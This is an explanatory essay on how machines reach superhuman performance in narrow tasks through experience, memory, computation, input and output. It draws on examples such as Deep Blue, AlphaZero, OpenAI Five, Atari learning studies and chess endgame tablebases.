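# Why machines can beat humans at a task without general intelligence: experience, memory, computation and senses

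## What superhuman performance is, and five routes to it

Many machines do one task better than any person and can do almost nothing else. A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster and more reliably than anyone, but it cannot work out which numbers a shopkeeper needs to multiply. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) call this kind of performance superhuman. They have disagreed about what it shows at least since 1997, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A machine might win because it is more generally intelligent than the people it beats. It might also win through any of five advantages that don't require general intelligence: more practice, more memory, more computation, better information, or faster and more precise action.

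The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014 that bats with their sonar, calculators and chess programs "already perform at superhuman levels in narrow domains". He distinguished them from any future machine with "enough general intelligence to substitute for humans across the board". The bat's advantage comes from an organ that people lack, not from greater intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026), which quotes Bostrom's remark, adds that the best chess program could not find its way to city hall, and that a self-driving car could not make a legal chess move even with a board in plain view of its cameras.

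### Superhuman at what, and compared with whom?

Superhuman performance means better results on a particular task than a particular group of people achieves under particular conditions. A claim of superhuman performance is incomplete unless it includes all three. It should also include the cost, because a machine that outperforms people but is too expensive to use will not replace anybody.

The task a machine wins at is often narrower than its name suggests. In April 2019 a team of programs from OpenAI beat OG, the world champions at Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), a survey of contests between people and game-playing programs, notes that the match allowed only a limited pool of characters. OpenAI then let the public play the programs for four days. The programs won 99.4% of the competitive games, but one team of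 people beat them ten times in a row. So OpenAI had shown something close to superhuman play at a restricted version of Dota 2. Similarly, we would expect the best Go player in the world to be able to play on a board of another size or lose on purpose, but most game-playing techniques of 2019 could do neither without further training.

Research groups at Google DeepMind have compared AI systems with very different groups of people. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems by percentile among adults who already have the skill in question, so a writing program is compared only with literate and fluent adults. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) The top grade, "superhuman", requires a system to outperform 100% of humans. The paper's examples, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist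 AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), include the chess programs AlphaZero and Stockfish. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), in its summary of the scheme, puts AlphaGo one grade lower, at "virtuoso", possibly because AlphaGo lost one game in its 4–1 win over the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing machines with a much broader group, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reserves "superintelligence" for a system that reliably outdoes tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. It fixes the year because better tools would otherwise keep raising the human standard. A program can easily beat the median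 adult in the first group and still lose to such a team of experts on the same problem.

*Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, grades how well machines perform compared with humans. It rates computer chess as "high-human" just before 1996, "superhuman" (the machine always wins) in 2006, and "efficient" in about 2016, when human advice had stopped improving the machine's play. Deep Blue's victory, by 3½ games to 2½, came early on that scale. The top grade is optimal play, which computers had reached in checkers by 2007. Optimal play isn't always superhuman, because in a game like tic-tac-toe anyone can learn to play perfectly with a little practice.

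### Conditions and costs

Whether a machine beats people at a task can depend on the conditions of the test alone. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 20 vision-language models, AI systems that take in images and text together, on 960 questions about pictures. People answered 66.9% correctly when they saw a picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards. They answered 81.0% correctly when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. On the same questions, 13 of the 20 models beat people who had only a glimpse, and six beat people who could take their time.

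Even the unhurried score is not the highest people can reach. On V*, a benchmark in the sample that asks about fine detail in large images, the published human accuracy is 98.95%, while Kang and colleagues' participants reached 60.6% at best. The two figures come from different items and answer formats, but some of the gap is probably because Kang and colleagues' participants used a fixed screen and could not zoom in. Most benchmark reports don't give readers enough information to correct for such differences. Of the 101 reports that Kang and colleagues audited, 52 gave no human score, and only one stated a time limit.

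Claims of superhuman performance on older language benchmarks rested on weaker comparisons with people. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined SuperGLUE, a collection of ten English-language tests on which the best programs of the time beat people at six. On almost all of the tests, the programs had answered every question and the people only a sample, in one case 3% of the items. On another test, the crowdworkers who supplied the human score earned an average of $3.60 an hour.

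Careful organizers can test humans and machines under the same conditions, but they still have to decide what counts as "the machine". ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that human testers received the same instructions and list of actions as the AI systems. A language model, however, plays these games through a harness, the software that passes it each new state of the game and carries its notes forward. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra at the maximum effort setting scored 62.7% in a standard harness that kept only the notes the model selected, and 98.6% in one that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next.

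Burnell and colleagues propose evaluating the whole system, including its tools, because developers deploy it that way and outsiders often cannot separate its parts. They concede that this approach has a drawback, since it is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

Those two runs cost $26,098 and $17,332. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, and estimates the electricity equivalent of their brain activity at under a tenth of a cent per game. The model's costs cover a whole test set, so they can't be compared directly with the human fee per game. The accounting is also unsettled. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reported that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch.

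### Narrow and general

A narrow domain is a bounded set of similar tasks, such as playing chess or reading retinal scans. General intelligence is the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks, including new ones. Researchers use the term "general intelligence" in two senses, and people often switch between them when arguing about machines.

In one sense, superhuman performance means doing well across a wide range of tasks. The purest version of this is the Legg-Hutter score, on which Genewein and colleagues model their own loose usage. It scores an agent on every task that a computer could in principle simulate, then averages the scores, giving more weight to simpler tasks. The weight halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that describes the task. Nobody can calculate this number for a real system, but it makes the idea of "more general" precise. A chess program, for example,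 scores well on a tiny fraction of the tasks and badly on almost all the others.

In the other sense, general intelligence is learning efficiency, or how much new skill a learner gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and practice. François Chollet's definition of intelligence is the best-known statement of this view. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) takes a similar view and aims to minimize the time needed to adapt to a new task. It rejects both the word "general" and anchoring benchmarks to human performance. The second rejection is a little odd, because the paper's own target is a system that can adapt to exceed people at anything they do.

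A system can do many tasks without being quick to learn new ones. If a company trained a thousand separate programs for a thousand tasks and combined them, the resulting system would be broad, but it might learn its next task no faster than it had learned its first.

### What happens in training and what happens in use

A programmer can write a machine's skill by hand. IBM's engineers did much of this for Deep Blue, whose rules for judging a chess position came from human experts. Most current AI systems get their skill by training instead. A neural network is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a procedure feeds the network examples or lets it act, measures how far the result falls short, and shifts the weights slightly to improve the next result. After many such shifts, the developers usually freeze the weights. To use the network, someone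 supplies a new input, and the computer runs the fixed formula on it.

A game-playing program can generate its own training experience through self-play, in which it plays against copies of itself and learns from the outcomes. Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained the backgammon program TD-Gammon this way in the early 1990s. Its network predicted the winner at each position, and training moved each prediction closer to the next one and the last prediction closer to the final result. One version lost a 40-game series to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point.

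Search happens during play. Before each move, a program can examine its possible moves, the replies to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on, and then choose the move that leads to the best positions. The tree of possibilities grows very fast. Canaan and colleagues put the number of possible moves in a Go position at about 300, so looking two moves ahead means 90,000 positions and looking four ahead means about eight billion. Chess has a smaller tree, which Deep Blue searched using special hardware and rules for ignoring poor branches. AlphaGo combined search with trained networks, so its skill came partly from training and partly from computation during the game.

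A system can also learn during use without any change to its weights. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3 that tries short batches of actions and writes confirmed rules, discarded hypotheses and reusable scripts to files. No weights are trained on the test games, so whatever the agent learns about a new game is in those files.

### The five routes

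Five kinds of resource can carry a machine past human performance. Call each of them a route.

Experience is the amount of practice or data a system has learned from. The psychologist Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, points out that AlphaGo trained on several human lifetimes of simulated play, whereas a person has well under a million hours to learn everything they will ever know.

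Memory is stored content that a system can retrieve exactly or almost exactly, whoever put it there. In Griffiths's example of the Rubik's cube, an enormous lookup table holds the shortest solution from every starting position, and none takes more than 20 moves. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, using methods that fit in a short booklet.

Computation is the processing done while solving a problem, and it varies in speed, depth and parallelism. Deep Blue's search is the standard example.

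Input is the information a system receives about its situation, such as the bat's echoes. OpenAI's Dota programs received a list of the health and attack strength of every unit in sight. A human player has to click on each unit to learn the same facts.

Output is the actions a system can take and how quickly and precisely it can take them. AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's program for the war game StarCraft II, beat two professional players in private matches that the company made public in January 2019. The main complaint was that the program could control many units at once more efficiently than humans can.

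Other authors have made lists that overlap with much of this one. Canaan and colleagues name seven dimensions along which a contest between a person and a program can be unfair. Griffiths lists three human limits: little time to learn, a single brain's worth of computation, and limited communication, meaning that people cannot copy the contents of one brain into another. Genewein and colleagues list advantages of digital machines that grow as computers improve.

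| Route | Canaan and colleagues: dimension of fairness | Griffiths: human limit | Genewein and colleagues: digital advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | Experience (time spent on this game and related ones) | Time; also communication, since machines can pool what they learn | Sharing of learning experiences |
| Memory | Knowledge (opening books, tables of positions) | Communication, since a machine can receive stored content ready-made | Working memory and memorization |
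| Computation | Compute (processing power, positions searched) | Computation | Internal processing speed |
| Input | Input (screen pixels or a structured list of objects) | None | Input speed |
| Output | Output (available actions, reaction speed, precision) | None | Output speed |
| No route | Psychological; common-sense | None | None |

The fit is loose in places. Canaan and colleagues' "knowledge" covers opening books as well as pre-trained neural networks, which are mostly a product of experience. Griffiths has no match for input and output because his "communication" is from brain to brain and excludes the senses and limbs. Genewein and colleagues also list the ability to move a program between computers and copy it perfectly. These have no row because copies help only through what they do, such as adding experience by practising in parallel or adding computation by dividing up a problem.

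People get tired and nervous, and machines don't. These two differences, listed in the table's last row, fit none of the five routes. Kasparov mentioned both fear and the need to rest after his match with Deep Blue, and the Go champion Ke Jie, who lost to AlphaGo, called psychological factors possibly "the weakest part of human beings". This gives machines an advantage that doesn't come from having more of anything, such as memory or computation. Nobody knows how many games it has decided. Canaan and colleagues consider adding artificial noise to a program in tense positions, but reasonably dismiss the idea because the aim is to build the best possible player.

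For a long time, common sense gave humans an advantage over machines. A person who sees a coin, a spider and a fire in an unfamiliar video game will collect the coin, attack the spider and avoid the fire. In 2019 Canaan and colleagues still called giving a program this kind of knowledge an unsolved problem. Large language models have since absorbed a great deal of it from human writing, and Genewein and colleagues judge that training on human data seems to produce systems that can reason with human concepts, at least to some degree. But a machine that beat humans in 2019 often did so without common sense, so its advantage along one of the routes had to be larger than the final score suggests.

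Canaan and colleagues also notice that we judge the advantages of humans and machines differently. Human sports regulate input and output, with weight classes and bans on certain drugs, but treat nearly everything else as skill. We praise a chess player for knowing more openings or calculating further ahead, yet people tend to call it unfair when a machine does the same. Anyone who says that memory or computation "isn't really intelligence" has to explain why we give a grandmaster credit for it. The taxonomy of routes identifies the kind of advantage but leaves open whether that advantage is part of intelligence.

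### Cutting a resource to human level

An advantage comes from a particular route if it would vanish when that one resource fell to the human level and everything else stayed the same. If Deep Blue could have examined only as many positions per move as Kasparov did, it would almost certainly have lost, even with its opening tables and its rules for judging positions. Its advantage therefore came from computation. After AlphaStar's first victories, DeepMind restricted its input in a similar way. The early version saw the whole visible map at once. The next version had to move a camera around the map, as people do, and it lost its one live match. This is the right kind of comparison, though a single game proves little.

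Instead of cutting the machine down, one could build the person up by giving Kasparov spare boards, tables of openings and eventually a computer. Canaan and colleagues take this idea to its extreme, where the assisted human merely relays moves from the same program they are playing against. Cutting the machine down also becomes absurd if taken too far. Any program works by following instructions, so if every advantage that looks mechanical were removed, nothing left could count as mastery of a game. The rule therefore cuts one resource at a time, and only to the human level.

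The human level is easier to specify for some resources than for others. Hours of practice can be counted. For computation, Canaan and colleagues consider watts, joules, neurons, storage and positions searched, and find problems with each. For example, a brain uses energy for much besides chess, and counting positions heavily favours computers. The choice of measure hardly affects the verdict on Deep Blue, but it will matter in closer cases.

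Two resources may also be necessary together, so that a cut to either one destroys the advantage. The result then has two routes. The rule applies to the moment of performance, because machines can turn one resource into another in advance. Building the table of Rubik's cube solutions took a great deal of computation, but even a slow computer can use the finished table if it has enough memory to hold it. The superhuman solution therefore counts as memory.

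A less obvious case is the opening book, a table of good early moves that a chess program looks up instead of calculating. The book's advantage comes from memory, even though its contents come from other players' games and analysis. Limiting the program to the number of games a grandmaster plays in a career would leave the book intact, while limiting it to what a grandmaster can recall at the board would remove much of the book. Humans can also use other people's experience; as Griffiths observes, a Go player can draw on what earlier generations wrote about the game. But the player can't recall all of it exactly.

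By contrast, AlphaGo's networks learned partly from records of professional games but contain no list of those games to consult. Cutting exact recall would therefore leave most of their skill in place, while cutting the number of games would not. When IBM's team prepared Deep Blue's opening book, they concentrated on the openings they expected Kasparov to play, but none of the preparation aimed specifically at him came up in the 1997 match. By the rule, that part of the book contributed nothing to the victory, which shows that a machine can have a resource far beyond human level and win for some other reason.

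A fast reaction is harder to assign to a single route. Burnell and colleagues treat processing speed as only partly cognitive, because it also depends on hardware and network speed. Their example is a self-driving car that has to identify hazards in time. The car's reaction includes recognizing the hazard, choosing a response and working the brakes. Its lead over human drivers comes from computation if slowing recognition and choice to human speed would eliminate it, and from output if making the brakes as slow as a driver's leg would. Quite possibly each accounts for part of the lead.

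Adding an artificial delay, the usual remedy in video games, cannot show whether a program's advantage comes from its input or its output, because the delay is the same length wherever it occurs. OpenAI gave its Dota programs a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, in theory comparable to a person's. The AI researcher Mike Cook, whose comments Canaan and colleagues report, still saw the programs interrupt spells and coordinate powerful abilities in ways that looked impossible for human players. So reaction time cannot have been the whole advantage. The programs received the state of every visible unit at each moment, and they could specify a target and a delay in exact numbers, while a person has to press keys and aim a mouse. Either difference may explain the rest of the advantage, and the matches alone do not show which one does.

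## More experience than a human lifetime allows

OpenAI's Dota programs had practiced far more than their opponents before the match, on top of any advantage from their view of the game and their exact commands. The difference in practice is easier to measure because the developers kept count. Programs get this much practice through self-play, which is easiest to follow in chess.

### How self-play turns computing power into experience

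*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero started with random weights and had the rules but no human games to learn from. Its network takes in a board position and returns a probability for each possible move and a forecast of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

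Training repeats a loop. To choose a move, the program simulates 800 continuations from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet tried often. It then picks a move in proportion to how often the simulations chose it. It plays both sides this way until the game ends and the rules supply the result. Every position in that game is now a training example, and the training procedure shifts the weights to reduce this error:

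error = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result and v is the network's forecast of it, so the first term grows when the forecast is wrong. The second term grows when the network's move probabilities, p, are low for the moves that the simulations favoured, π. The third term discourages very large weights, θ, and the constant c sets how strongly. The improved network plays the next games, which make better training examples because it guides the simulations better.

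The loop runs without people, so the amount of experience depends mainly on how many computers the developers can pay for. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialized chips to play the games and 64 newer ones to adjust the weights. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, which would have taken about five years with only one of the 5,000 chips. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would finish about 180,000 games, and AlphaZero played that many in a little over two minutes.

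After four hours of training, AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish, a champion chess program. The fully trained version played a 100-game match against Stockfish, winning 28 games and drawing the other 72. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish, but its network had learned in training which positions were worth examining. A person examines far fewer positions than either program, so against people AlphaZero had an advantage in computation as well as experience. That experience was specific to one game, because Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each, and the Go network learned nothing from the 44 million games of chess.

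TD-Gammon had progressed in the same way at backgammon a quarter of a century earlier. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that the network played so badly at first that some games lasted several thousand moves, while games between people usually take 50 or 60. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit exposed pieces and protect its own, and within tens of thousands it had learned more sophisticated ideas. After 200,000 games, a network that received only the raw board played about as well as Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from expert games.

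The version that nearly drew with Bill Robertie wasn't entirely self-taught, because Tesauro had added descriptions of the board that encoded expert concepts. It also stopped improving with practice after about 1.5 million games, according to *TD Gammon* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

### OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of practice

OpenAI (2019) reports that its system OpenAI Five had played about 45,000 years of Dota against itself, or about 394 million hours, by the time it beat OG. Greg Brockman of OpenAI, in an interview reproduced in The Verge Today's *Openai dota 2 bot ai five 5v5 matches*, suggested that a person needs 12,000 to 20,000 hours to turn professional. On those figures, OpenAI Five had practised 20,000 to 33,000 times as much as a professional, and every 8 to 13 minutes of training gave it as much practice as a person needs to turn professional. If 10,000 hours are enough, it had practised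 nearly 40,000 times as much.

These ratios may be too low, because OpenAI's rate of 250 years of play a day may not count each of the team's five characters separately. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* equates 10.7 years of play against the public with 12 minutes of training, which fits OpenAI's rate only if the 10.7 years count each character separately and the 250 years do not.

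Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that they ran each game at about half normal speed because the machines could then handle slightly more than twice as many at once. At that speed, the system must have been running roughly 180,000 games at any moment to produce 250 years of play a day.

An earlier version had lost to professionals in August 2018 after about 10,000 years of practice. That was already more than 4,000 times the practice Brockman's professional needs, so the system learned far less from each hour than its opponents had. OpenAI credits the later victory to eight times more training computation, which came from longer training. The final version won 99.9% of its games against the 2018 version.

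During the four days of public play, OpenAI Five faced 3,193 teams in 7,257 competitive games and lost 42 of them, to 29 teams. The 99.4% win rate includes 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, some as soon as both sides had chosen their characters. Without those games, the rate is 99.0%.

ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how one team won ten games in a row. The players avoided large battles, advanced along whichever path the programs were not defending, and used invisibility to attack buildings and escape. They also bought equipment for destroying buildings, and the programs were slow to defend their main building. OpenAI had switched off learning for the event, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes, so the programs could not learn to counter these tactics.

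Even 45,000 years of practice could leave such a gap because OpenAI Five trained only against versions of itself. The latest version played against its own copy in 80% of training games and against older versions in the rest, so it never practised against a strategy that none of them used. Tesauro had described this danger in 1995: a self-taught program might explore only a narrow part of a game and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself. Backgammon's dice reduce the danger by forcing variety on the players. OpenAI randomized the characters and equipment in its training games for a similar reason, but that evidently did not produce opponents who played like the team that won ten times.

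According to Canaan and colleagues, Mike Cook had warned in 2018 that the programs might fail in situations that had never come up in self-play. Brockman thought the system could have learned to deal with invisibility. But hand-written rules decided such things as the order in which the programs bought equipment, and he called these rules a weakness that training would not change.

### Why copies can pool experience and people cannot

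The 45,000 years of practice were the combined total for many copies of one network playing at the same time. About once a minute, each game machine sent its latest results to a central group of up to 1,536 processors. Each processor took a random sample of these results and calculated how the network's weights should change. The system averaged the proposed changes and applied them to one shared set of weights. The copies then downloaded these weights, so a mistake in one game could improve play in all the others.

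The averaging works because all the copies have the same structure and nearly the same weights, so slightly raising a particular weight has much the same effect in every copy. Two people's brains don't have parts that match up in this way, so nobody could average what two chess players have learned. Griffiths gives the example of an intelligent machine being eaten by a tiger, which need not be a bad outcome if the machine can first transfer what it has learned to another machine.

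People can learn a program's conclusions and pass them on, as they did with TD-Gammon's. For some thirty years nearly all backgammon experts had answered three particular opening rolls with a risky move called slotting. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis by TD-Gammon that favoured a different move. A few top players tried it and did well in tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from competition. Players could learn in a few minutes of reading what the program had needed a great many games to find. But they learned only a rule for three rolls and could not copy the network's judgment of all the other positions. The expert Kit Woolsey considered that judgment far better than his own, and attributed it partly to "the ability to play many more games than a human can play".

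### Where developers can buy experience, and where they cannot

Self-play worked in these games because a computer could simulate the whole game exactly, and much faster than people could play it. A developer could always generate another million games of backgammon. Tesauro contrasted this with financial trading, where a program may have only a fixed amount of historical data to learn from. A developer cannot add to that data with simulated stock prices, because they would not show how real traders would have behaved.

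A simulation can be useful without being exact. OpenAI trained a system entirely in simulation to turn a block with a robotic hand, then used it to control a physical hand. Still, OpenAI says the amount of experience its methods require can be impractical outside games and simulations.

The computer also has to tell whether an attempt succeeded. The rules define a win in both chess and Dota, but a Dota program makes about 20,000 decisions before the game ends, so OpenAI added smaller rewards for events such as collecting resources. Berner and colleagues say these were important for successful training. A program that writes software can run tests on its work, and one that writes mathematical proofs can submit them to a proof checker. No comparable test exists for whether a eulogy comforted the family, and collecting people's opinions takes far more work than detecting checkmate.

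The task also has to stay the same long enough for the practice to be useful. Dota's publisher changes the game regularly, and the OpenAI team had to adapt its network more than twenty times to changes in the game and in the network's design. The team moved to a new version of Dota only eight days before the match with OG, which Berner and colleagues say would have been impossible if they had needed to restart training. They dropped one character, Lich, because an update had changed his abilities. OpenAI also tried training with 25 characters instead of 17. With the added characters, the programs reached roughly the 95th percentile of human players, but did not reach a professional level in time for the match.

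Medicine doesn't meet most of these conditions. Nobody can run a million courses of chemotherapy overnight, and the result of each may take years to appear. A machine can still learn from more patients than any doctor will meet, because hospitals can pool their records. But those records come from treating real patients, so a developer can't get more of them by renting more computers.

### How quickly people learn

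For *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues recruited people online to play one of four Atari games that they had not played before. The instructions mentioned only which keys to use. They beat random play within a minute. In three of the four games, participants reached the score of a professional game tester within 15 minutes, although the tester had practised for two hours.

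Tsividis and colleagues compared people with Double DQN, a program that learns by trial and error from the images on the screen, in four video games. In all four, people needed only a few minutes to pass the scores that the program had reached after 46 and 115 hours. In two of the games, Frostbite and Venture, they also beat the score it had reached after 920 hours. This even split was expected, because the researchers had picked two games in which people did better than the program in the end and two in which they did worse.

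Tsividis and colleagues themselves call the 46-hour and 115-hour comparisons unfair, because people start with a working visual system and the program has to learn to see from scratch. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues tried to measure how much prior knowledge helps. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They then made versions that looked different but had the same rules. A new group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

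| Version of the game | Average time to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Plain coloured blocks in place of recognizable objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| As with the disguised empty space, but no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
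| Objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues hidden | 20 minutes | 40 |

So people learn quickly partly because they already know a lot. They seem to rely less on knowing what a key is for than on general expectations, such as that distinct objects matter and that similar-looking things behave alike. The 20-minute figure probably understates how hard the last version was. Many participants gave up, even though the researchers more than doubled the pay, and several of those who finished said they had to memorize the game.

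Another experiment by Tsividis and colleagues only appears to contradict this. They blurred the birds, fish, crabs and clams in Frostbite until players could not identify them, and first-game scores did not change significantly. But birds in Frostbite push the player around, which nobody would expect, so recognizing one doesn't help much. The blurred animals also still stood out as objects. Reading the instruction manual, by contrast, raised the average first score from 356 points to 1,848, about what people otherwise reached after five minutes of play.

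Prior knowledge doesn't explain the whole difference between people and the programs of that time. Dubey and colleagues also tested both on a simpler game. People needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while a learning program designed for games with rare rewards needed about four million with either set. The unfamiliar pictures therefore cut the human advantage from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600. Even if people had slowed down elevenfold, as they did in the hardest version of the larger game, their advantage would still have been more than a hundredfold. They would also still have had knowledge that changing the pictures can't remove, such as that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left.

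### Machines that learn from little practice

Programs have since become much faster learners. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, which learned each of 26 Atari games from only two hours of play. Its median score was 116% of the human score, and it beat people in 14 games. DQN, an older program, reached a median of 96% with 500 times as much data. The usual human score for these games comes from a tester who had also practised for two hours, so this was a rare comparison in which the program and the human had equal practice time.

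Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained five large networks together on the same 26 games and averaged their estimates of how good each action was. After two hours of play, this system reached 96% of the human score, against 84% for one such network. (Both figures average only the middle half of the results, so they can't be compared directly with EfficientZero's median.) Training the five networks took about eight times as much computation as training one. Making one network five times larger took even more computation and lowered the score to 72%. Developers can therefore replace some experience with computation, by having the program learn more from each minute of play, but only with a suitable design. The 26 games leave out those that need advanced exploration or memory, where the programs would probably do worse.

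A program also needs less practice if knowledge is built in beforehand. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) describes EMPA, a program that plans using an explicit theory it forms of a game's objects and rules. On 79 of 90 simple games, its learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's, and it learned faster than people on about two-thirds of them. *Building AIs that learn and think like people*, a commentary on the Alignment Forum, objects that the programmers hard-coded much of the solution and tuned it to their own set of games, and that the method would not be feasible for Atari. If that's right, EMPA shows the value of the right prior knowledge but doesn't show how a machine could acquire it.

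Large language models acquire much of their experience from text. When ARC Prize (2026) launched its unfamiliar games in March, it reported that humans scored 100% and the leading AI systems 0.26%. Later that year, GPT-6 Astra reached the far higher scores given earlier. ARC Prize found that once the model had worked out how a level functioned, it generally needed no more actions than people did, and often fewer. This comparison covers only the levels that Astra completed. Even so, the old observation that machines need hundreds of times more practice than people no longer holds for every new task.

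Griffiths calculates that reading aloud the text used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would take more than 5,000 years at 150 words a minute. A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of that. In the BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023, researchers train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly the most a child hears by the age of 13. A harder track allows 10 million.

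In the first round, the best entries scored higher than some models trained on trillions of words on the organizers' tests, which mostly cover grammar and language understanding. So a machine can learn a good deal about language from as many words as a child hears. But the entries lack the large models' broad knowledge, and many read the same words over and over. For the 2025 round, the organizers limited entrants to ten passes through the text, which still allows up to a billion words of reading. In the 2024 round, entries that used more computation tended to do better, much as in the Atari experiments. None of the entries that combined text with images beat the organizers' baselines, so nobody had yet shown in this contest that pictures can make up for missing words.

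### What should count as experience?

All these comparisons count human experience only from birth or from the first game. Griffiths suggests that evolution has already given people something like pre-training on a much larger set of data. Human ancestors who needed thousands of examples to recognize a tiger would have died before seeing that many. In this view, people learn in two steps, first through evolution and then through their own experience, while a machine that starts from random weights has to do it all in one. Its need for enormous amounts of data is then less surprising.

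But evolution can only pass on what fits into the genome. Human DNA has about three billion letters, each of which can take four values, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes, and some of that has to describe organs other than the brain. This is far too little to record our ancestors' experiences, but enough to provide a useful start. For comparison, OpenAI Five's network had about 159 million weights, which take up some 640 megabytes at four bytes each. So the genome could hold general expectations about objects and people, along with a good way of learning.

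Others, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, point out that a child takes in much more than words. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres, and if each carries 10 bytes a second, the child has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes. A large language model of early 2024 trained on about 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words) of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. By his estimate, the child has received about 50 times as much data as the model.

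The factor of 50 depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. In later talks LeCun assumed one byte per fibre per second and a newer model with about 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which makes the two totals roughly equal. On either estimate, children learn from far fewer words than language models do, but not from far less data.

The estimate doesn't show that children need all those bytes. Most of what reaches the eye hardly differs from what reached it a moment earlier, and an hour of looking at the ceiling counts as much in the estimate as an hour with a picture book. Children born blind receive almost none of this data, yet they learn to speak and reason. They have touch and hearing, but those senses carry much less data than sight. Text is also unusually concentrated, since other people have already picked out what was worth saying.

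The same accounting gives an odd result for Dota. OpenAI Five received about 16,000 numbers at each step, 7.5 times per second of play. At one byte per number, 45,000 years of play is about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ bytes. By LeCun's original estimate, a twenty-year-old professional has received about 8 × 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes since birth. The machine's lead in experience shrinks from a factor of at least 20,000 to about 20, because the count now includes everything the professional has seen, not only Dota.

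Some of that earlier life helps a person learn Dota, as the experiments with disguised games suggest. It is better to call this prior knowledge than practice, for machines as well as people. If infancy counts as training for a human player, then reading trillions of words counts as training for Astra. The choice matters less for OpenAI Five, because it started from random weights and spent all of its 394 million hours on Dota.

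## More memory

Practice changes a network's weights, but nobody can look up a particular game in them. Some machines beat people more simply, by storing the answers and finding the right one. Chess endgames are the clearest example because the stored answers are perfect.

### Perfect play by lookup

An endgame tablebase lists every position that a small set of chess pieces can form, with the result of each if both sides play perfectly. One such set is a white king and queen against a lone black king. Without pawns, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the result, so a program needs to consider only ten squares for the black king. The white king can then be on at most 60 squares and the queen on 62, which gives 37,200 arrangements, including several hundred that are illegal or duplicates.

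The program works backwards, starting by marking every position in which Black is in checkmate. Then it finds the positions from which White can move into one of those and labels them as wins in one move. Next it finds the positions in which every Black move leads to a win in one, then the positions from which White can reach any of those, and so on. When a pass adds no new labels, the remaining positions are draws. With a king and queen, White nearly always wins, in at most ten moves.

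A capture leaves fewer pieces on the board, and a pawn that reaches the far side turns into another piece, usually a queen. The program therefore has to finish the smaller tables before the larger ones that lead into them, and table size rises very fast with each added piece. In 2018, Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man finished the first free table of all positions with seven pieces, including kings, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. The table covers about 420 trillion positions and takes up 18.4 terabytes.

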